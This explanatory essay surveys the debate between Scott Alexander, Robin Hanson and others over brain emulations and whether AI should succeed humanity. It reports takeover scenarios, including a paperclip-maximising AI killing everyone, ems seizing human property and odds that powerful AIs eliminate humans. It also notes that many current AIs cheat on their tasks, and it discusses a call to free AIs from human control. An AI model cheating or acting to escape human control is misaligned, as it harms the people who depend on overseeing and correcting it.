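Alexander's doubts about consciousness are the least developed part of the review. He isn't sure what it would mean for drugged, single-minded ems to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". That is a reason to think their experience would be dull, but not that they would have none. A surgeon absorbed in an operation may have no stray thoughts for an hour, but she is conscious throughout. Hanson overstates Alexander's view when he says that Alexander can't see people focused on their work as conscious or of any moral value. Alexander was writing about minds that had lost the ability to focus on anything else.

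The computer scientist Lance Fortnow guessed, in a review of the book on his blog Computational Complexity, that we would get machines able to do many human tasks without true consciousness. Hanson replied in the comments that, unless consciousness involves new physics, we will never know more than we do now about which physical systems are really conscious, and will learn only which ones act as if they think they are. If he is right, nobody could check whether any of the ems in a heavily edited economy were still conscious.

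Caplan accused Hanson of only pretending to stay neutral on this question. Hanson writes very little about biological humans in the book, which Caplan thinks makes sense only if Hanson takes ems to be conscious. Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis. But when Caplan asked him to score possible futures from 0 to 10, in a post on Econlib (2016), he gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to one that reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of continuing further, and 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after that. Hanson insisted that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the total is so large. Even so, reaching the em stage adds 3 points, thirty times as much, which is hard to explain unless ems, or the minds that come after them, have experiences that matter.

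Alexander ends the review more calmly than he began. If the Ascended Economy has no conscious thought, or only stable artificial bliss, he can, "with a certain amount of horror-suppressing", write it off as morally neutral. Biological humans might live beside it in "Amish-style enclaves", comfortable on their investment income. He rates this outcome slightly below a future run by an AI that shares human values, and well above what we have any right to expect. In "Meditations on Moloch" he had counted an economy with nobody in it as one of two catastrophes, but he can be calmer about it here because humans survive alongside it.

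Caplan doubts that they would. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations pass in one calendar year, the chance of seizure in that year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" of humans living on as retirees. Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, but a long record of respecting property might make seizure less likely. Even at a tenth of his rate, though, the yearly risk would be about 5%, which is high for an enclave meant to last.

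### Which would come first?

The book's scenario depends on ems arriving before other AI can do human work, and Alexander thought this was the weakest part of the book. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson had guessed in 2012 that his own part of AI research had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and most of the experts he asked gave similar figures. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

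Alexander objected that Hanson had relied on informal conversations instead of surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years. Hanson had also apparently not asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would work. Alexander argued that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings. In 2016 the OpenWorm project was still reluctant to say that its simulated nematode, a worm with very few neurons, behaved much like a real one.

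The estimate depended heavily on which experts were asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's method to his own sample and got 372 years, but a larger 2016 survey gave 36. The method also assumes steady progress, which is risky when computing power is growing exponentially. A sum of money that doubles every year reaches a tenth of its target only a little over three years before it reaches the whole. Some of Hanson's later respondents reported acceleration, including Henry Kautz, who in 2016 said he had noticed it in language over the previous five years.

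Hanson kept to his estimate for some time. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years. He still thought brain emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach that level first.

By late 2026 AI was doing a great deal of skilled work, though nobody had emulated a human brain. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with thirty-five when he ran it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*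 reports that AI often completes very large programming jobs if the results are easy to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding, an early step in Alexander's battery story.

Alexander was therefore right about the order, which weakens Hanson's best reply. Employers might well repair and reuse the habits of a mind copied from a person, but an AI built another way need not have those habits. Hanson had said that the em world "contains much more of what most of us would count as human value".

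## Whether AI should succeed humanity

Alexander considered whether an AI that was never a copy of a person might still be a good successor to humanity in *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on 22 January 2024 on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was addressing Google co-founder Larry Page and the effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, rather than Hanson. Page had reportedly fallen out with Elon Musk after calling him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and accelerationists had written on a website that they had "no affinity for biological humans". Alexander at first thought this was an irreconcilable difference in values, but then found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side.

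In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs are smarter than humans but have recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully beside humans, some of whom merge with them to become cyborgs, and the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to relationships. The new civilisation remembers them fondly and makes art as far beyond our understanding as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman's.

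In the pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paper clips. It isn't conscious, it does science only to make better paper clips, and it destroys all records of human history to use their atoms. Alexander calls his Ascended Economy a less extreme version of this. He expects the default outcome to fall between the two stories, and he could call it "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on which features it took from each.

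### What a successor would need

Consciousness matters most to Alexander, because a universe that lost it forever might have lost everything. Any mind clever enough to outcompete us may have to be conscious, but it is also possible that only a few of the useful ways to process information produce consciousness. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence that AIs are not conscious, since brain waves may only be the way neurons do something that other hardware does differently.

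He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of GPT already run at once, but he isn't sure whether copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

AIs that succeed humanity might not keep all of art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics, but art may come mostly from a drive to signal to others, and minds that relate to each other differently might not have that drive. Hanson's theory that shared music proves loyalty supports the worry about art. Engineers can adjust what an AI responds to, so its enjoyment of a song would prove very little about its loyalty.

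One reader objected that if AIs feel joy, it shouldn't matter whether the joy comes from anything we would call art. Another answered that anyone who ignores where joy comes from ends up endorsing wireheading.

Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default, and he is more confident of this than of anything else in the essay. He argues that surgeons could already implant a gun in someone's arm, but doing so would be a terrible idea. Similarly, an implanted calculator would not be much better than a handheld one, and a real merger would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer count as the same brain.

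The merged mind would also soon fall behind AI alone. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess engines could beat engines playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for merged minds to end before the surgery becomes possible, which would remove the cyborgs from his optimistic story.

### The alien fleet

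Even if AIs pass every test, Alexander feels some resistance, and he uses a thought experiment to find out why. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would say humans should defeat them with some clever trick if they could. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

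Alexander concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the aliens' good qualities. He would be most willing to accept AIs replacing humanity if they didn't want to do so by force.

A reader suggested that we approve of resistance mainly because it deters later invaders, and that this reason doesn't apply if AI replaces humanity only once. Deterrence may explain how people came to approve of resistance. But someone facing a killer has a reason to fight back even if nobody will ever hear about it.

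A rule against force still permits many outcomes, including one in the optimistic story where humanity might die out because of sexbots without anyone violating a right. The rule covers only how a successor takes over, so Alexander still needs the other tests to judge whether what follows is good.

Alexander leaves open whether the future should be human, but says that AIs he would be comfortable handing it to "won't appear by default". Making a successor we can be proud of takes the same work as making one we can trust to decide what happens to humanity. So even someone who shares Page's hopes for digital life has a reason to support that work.

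### Hanson's case for AIs as descendants

Hanson has argued for accepting AI in writing and interviews that are relevant to Alexander's essay but don't respond to it. The oldest is a comment on a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A forum user later reposted the comment as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared machines that would surpass humans at everything and destroy what we value along the way. Hanson copied the passage, replaced the words for machines with "descendants", and argued that the concern hardly changed.

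He argues that human power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster whenever power has grown faster. Because lifespans have not shortened, people now see more change within one lifetime. They increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike, and this would be true even if nobody built an AI.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow AI down until researchers could give it stable and desirable goals. Hanson called this approach "value totalitarianism", which he defined as trying to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything related to values, and being willing to sacrifice growth to do it. He noted that either every team building AI would have to adopt good values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. Alexander later gave his Gardener much the same job as that first team. Hanson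 doubted that the plan was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power, but granted that it deserved consideration.

Hanson returned to the subject in a blog post in spring 2023, after ChatGPT had made human-level AI seem much closer. He argued that people who fear AI mostly fear the future. He expects economic and technological change to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, with culture keeping pace. Even purely human descendants would then be "unaligned" with us, and some of them would arrive while we were still alive. He listed three ways in which the scenario where one AI suddenly takes over differs from this: the AI is made of different stuff, changes faster, and is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. The third difference is a large concession, because Alexander's example of the alien fleet is about exactly that.

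In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a Quillette essay, Hanson added an argument from evolution. Evolution made us wary of strange and powerful rivals, but it also made us favour our descendants, even very different ones. AIs, he says, are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and he thinks most of these have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. He argues that we are now training AIs to express and value laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build.

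Hanson compares AI to settling space. Someone might want to forbid people to leave Earth because space is so big that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks this would be a mistake, since no space people exist yet and any future ones will be our descendants. He sees AIs as our descendants too, though they will spread out among possible kinds of mind instead of through space.

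### What makes something a child

The forum user who reposted the 2012 comment objected that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child" doesn't mean we should treat it like one. The user argued that somebody has to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter.

In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson defined a descendant more exactly as something in the future that shares features with you because you caused it to have them. He says this is a technical term from the theory of natural selection, not a metaphor. The definition excludes the bomb, which behaves nothing like us, but includes an AI trained on human writing, at least to the extent that the AI has picked up human ways.

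But if descent comes in degrees, people have a reason to care which AI they get. Suppose a company could build one AI that keeps a tenth of our habits and values, or another that keeps half. Each copy of the second would pass on five times as much of us. People who cared only about leaving descendants in Hanson's sense would prefer the second, unless the first would make more than five times as many copies. On this view, trying to align AI with human values looks rather like parents trying to pass on their values to their children. Hanson's argument supports leaving AIs alone only if alignment would badly damage their ability to compete.

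In his space example, he also concedes that some hostility to space people might make sense for those who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. Most parents are in that position with AI, because machines may inherit their culture but not their DNA.

In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson complains that many people who worry about AI describe it as an "alien armada" coming from another star. He says AIs can't be rivals yet because they don't exist. He doesn't name Alexander, and his complaint doesn't really answer Alexander's thought experiment. Alexander uses aliens to show that admirable qualities don't give anyone a right to kill. Being someone's child doesn't give that right either, since parents can love a grown son and still defend themselves if he attacks them.

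Hanson agrees that it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans, and he looks to shared institutions to prevent it. Most people don't care about most retirees, but they don't kill them and take their savings. Hanson says this is because everyone relies on the same law and property rights, so anyone who helped kill and rob them would have to wonder who was next. AIs would have the same worry if they shared our law, finance and government, but not if they lived under separate institutions.

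This is a good reason to bring AIs into human institutions, but it is weaker when everyone can see that the robbery will stop at one group. Majorities have often robbed minorities who lived under the same laws, and the line between humans and AIs would be easy to draw. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on Hanson's views, also doubts that legal and social incentives would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power. One of Carlsmith's readers thought AIs might not unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else.

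### Does the case for doom prove too much?

Hanson went further after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he paraphrases them as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how selection or training shaped it. For instance, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. In his paraphrase, they conclude that powerful AIs will want strange things and will kill us to get most of them. They also conclude that the AIs will have little of value, since joy and other valuable states of mind are rare among possible minds.

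Hanson replies that this argument would condemn any descendants who differ from us. Culture trains humans too, and later generations will be different. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the argument implies that they will kill us and that nobody will be happy afterwards. He therefore thinks an earlier step in the argument must be wrong. He suspects that joy is common, that a mind's training does give some indication of what it will want, and that humans may have a long time to react to AIs and reward good behaviour.

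Some people told Hanson that AI differs because it could change faster. He isn't sure why clock time should matter, rather than how fast events seem to the creatures involved. But clock time matters to the humans because they need it to notice a problem and respond.

Others told Hanson that human desires are harder to change than an AI's. He answers that culture makes humans quite pliable. But according to his own theory of foragers and farmers, thousands of years of farming did not remove the taste for leisure and equality. Our grandchildren will inherit whatever kept that taste alive, and an em would start with it too. Other AIs have only what their designers and training give them, so the case for doom could apply to them without applying to our grandchildren.

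Readers of a reposted copy argued about how predictable the results of training are. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things and new products can set them off. He thought developers might foresee similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald doubted that this reasoning would have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. Another reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Boudry argues that breeders made most dogs gentle by choosing which ones reproduced, and that people now choose which AIs get built and mostly want friendly ones.

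Boudry's comparison to dog breeding supports Hanson's optimism about training only while humans keep control. A breeder who let dogs choose their own mates could not count on gentle puppies for long. Yet Hanson's essay in Quillette appeared under a call to free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become".

### A reason to accept change, or to control it

Carlsmith accepts Hanson's facts for the sake of argument. If human values, even without AI, would drift until our descendants created a world we would find worthless, Carlsmith says that people who care whether the future has value would need to exert more control over it. Hanson wants the comparison with human descendants to make us calmer about AI, but it could equally make us more worried about human descendants.

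Hanson's claim that ordinary descendants will be as alien as AIs could even strengthen the case for gambling on Alexander's Gardener. To someone who accepts the claim but still judges the future by present values, a future left to competition looks worse, which makes the gamble look better.

Hanson usually answers by pointing to our ancestors. In the Info-Tech interview, he says they might refuse to embrace us because we have betrayed their gods and traditions, but we readily embrace them. He says future AIs will likewise see themselves as human. Carlsmith thinks this kind of approval proves nothing, since almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of whatever process gave it its values.

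He would ask instead whether the ancient Greeks, if they understood everything we could tell them, would be glad they hadn't made our values more like theirs. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't use this defence of change, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing us out, their example gives us no reason to welcome future values that would horrify us.

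Carlsmith also rejects some of Hanson's talk of brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paper clips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who follows moral rules. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that current AI training is less innocent, since it does not create a mind from scratch. He also shares Hanson's discomfort with controlling the values of future people, and thinks AI alignment researchers should take that discomfort seriously.

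### Drift that selection no longer corrects

Over the last few years, Hanson has become more worried about human culture, particularly about cultural drift, which he defines as change that selection no longer corrects. He accepts much of the broader category of value drift, but objects when a change in values leaves a culture less able to survive and nothing reverses it.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk Hanson gave in 2024. He argued that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. As evidence, he told Info-Tech that rivers, rainforests and coral reefs, where habitats are fragmented and species small, have produced more of today's life than large open habitats have. Three centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Now it has a few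 very big ones, which rarely die because of peace and wealth. Technology and business practices still improve quickly within a culture, but the norms that a whole culture shares face little competition. However, the analogy with species is loose, because cultures can improve without dying out by copying a successful neighbour.

Hanson pictures cultures as a cloud of points that must stay inside a moving region to thrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the region moves one step per generation and selection closes half of the gap between the cloud and the region each time. The gap then settles at 1/0.5, or two steps. If the region moves ten steps per generation and selection closes only a twentieth of the gap, the gap grows towards 10/0.05, or 200 steps. A culture might well collapse before it got that far behind.

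Hanson expects our civilisation to peak, decline and give way to others that reject much of what we value. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed him for The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, summarises this as collapse followed by "a more adaptive successor", which could be human. The prospect has made Hanson sound a little more like Alexander. He has said his key request is to try to save cherished parts of our culture from the civilisations that come next.

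Yet one of Hanson's remedies for cultural drift is to let competition shape AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful if human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. Most people oppose letting capitalism run much more of human life, but they seem more willing to let it run the world of AIs, where it could select strongly enough to end drift. People might prevent this by loving AIs enough to protect them from the market, or by fearing them enough to force them to follow human culture, which is how Hanson describes alignment. He prefers a middle attitude that treats AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic".

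In *The End of Culture* (July 2026), Hanson writes that cultural drift "might be fixed soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy". He proposes that humans learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments and persuade people to value adaptation, which he thinks is the hardest part. One of his suggestions is to have markets estimate how well a small group will do in the long run, and to reward or fire its leaders as the estimate rises or falls.

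The AI remedy would fix drift mainly by changing who makes up the civilisation. AI cultures could flourish while human ones kept declining. A reader asked Hanson why we would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also pointed out that "adaptive" might describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI that makes money for its owner. Selection for profit produces the last of these, and might not preserve anything Hanson values.

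When Info-Tech asked about his hopes, Hanson said it wasn't very important to him that the future share all his cultural values. He wants it to be big and full of creatures that are about as content as most humans have been, or find their lives about as meaningful. An AI civilisation that felt nothing would fail both this standard and Alexander's test of consciousness. Hanson worries less than Alexander about that outcome because he thinks joy is common among possible minds.

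Alexander fears the changes that competition would make. Hanson now fears nearly the opposite, change that competition doesn't correct, and he wants to restore some of the competitive pressure that modern wealth relaxed.

### Alexander's odds

In *My AI Opinions*, posted on 11 June 2026, Alexander estimates some of the risks to humanity but doesn't discuss whether AI could be an acceptable successor. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. He would put the chance at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal business incentives encouraged. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war, will permanently curtail its potential. If any AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.8 × 0.7,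 or 56%.

Part of Alexander's optimism resembles Hanson's claim that AIs inherit our culture. Language models already seem to know the full complexity of human values, which people once feared nobody could teach a machine, and Alexander finds the models "surprisingly friendly". He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave worse in many others. He takes this to suggest that models have a general sense of good and evil by human standards, so training them to be good in some ways may make them good in others. Still, he thinks human-like values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and he notes that many current AIs cheat on their tasks.

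He gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, but only a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. The difference includes futures with "very effective breads-and-circuses", which keep people happy while sacrificing important parts of the human condition. Someone who let the inhabitants decide would count these futures as successes. In his optimistic story of 2024, he let sexbots end the human race. He now lists them with super-addictive drugs as something to push back against, though he thinks it would be disappointing to have none at all.
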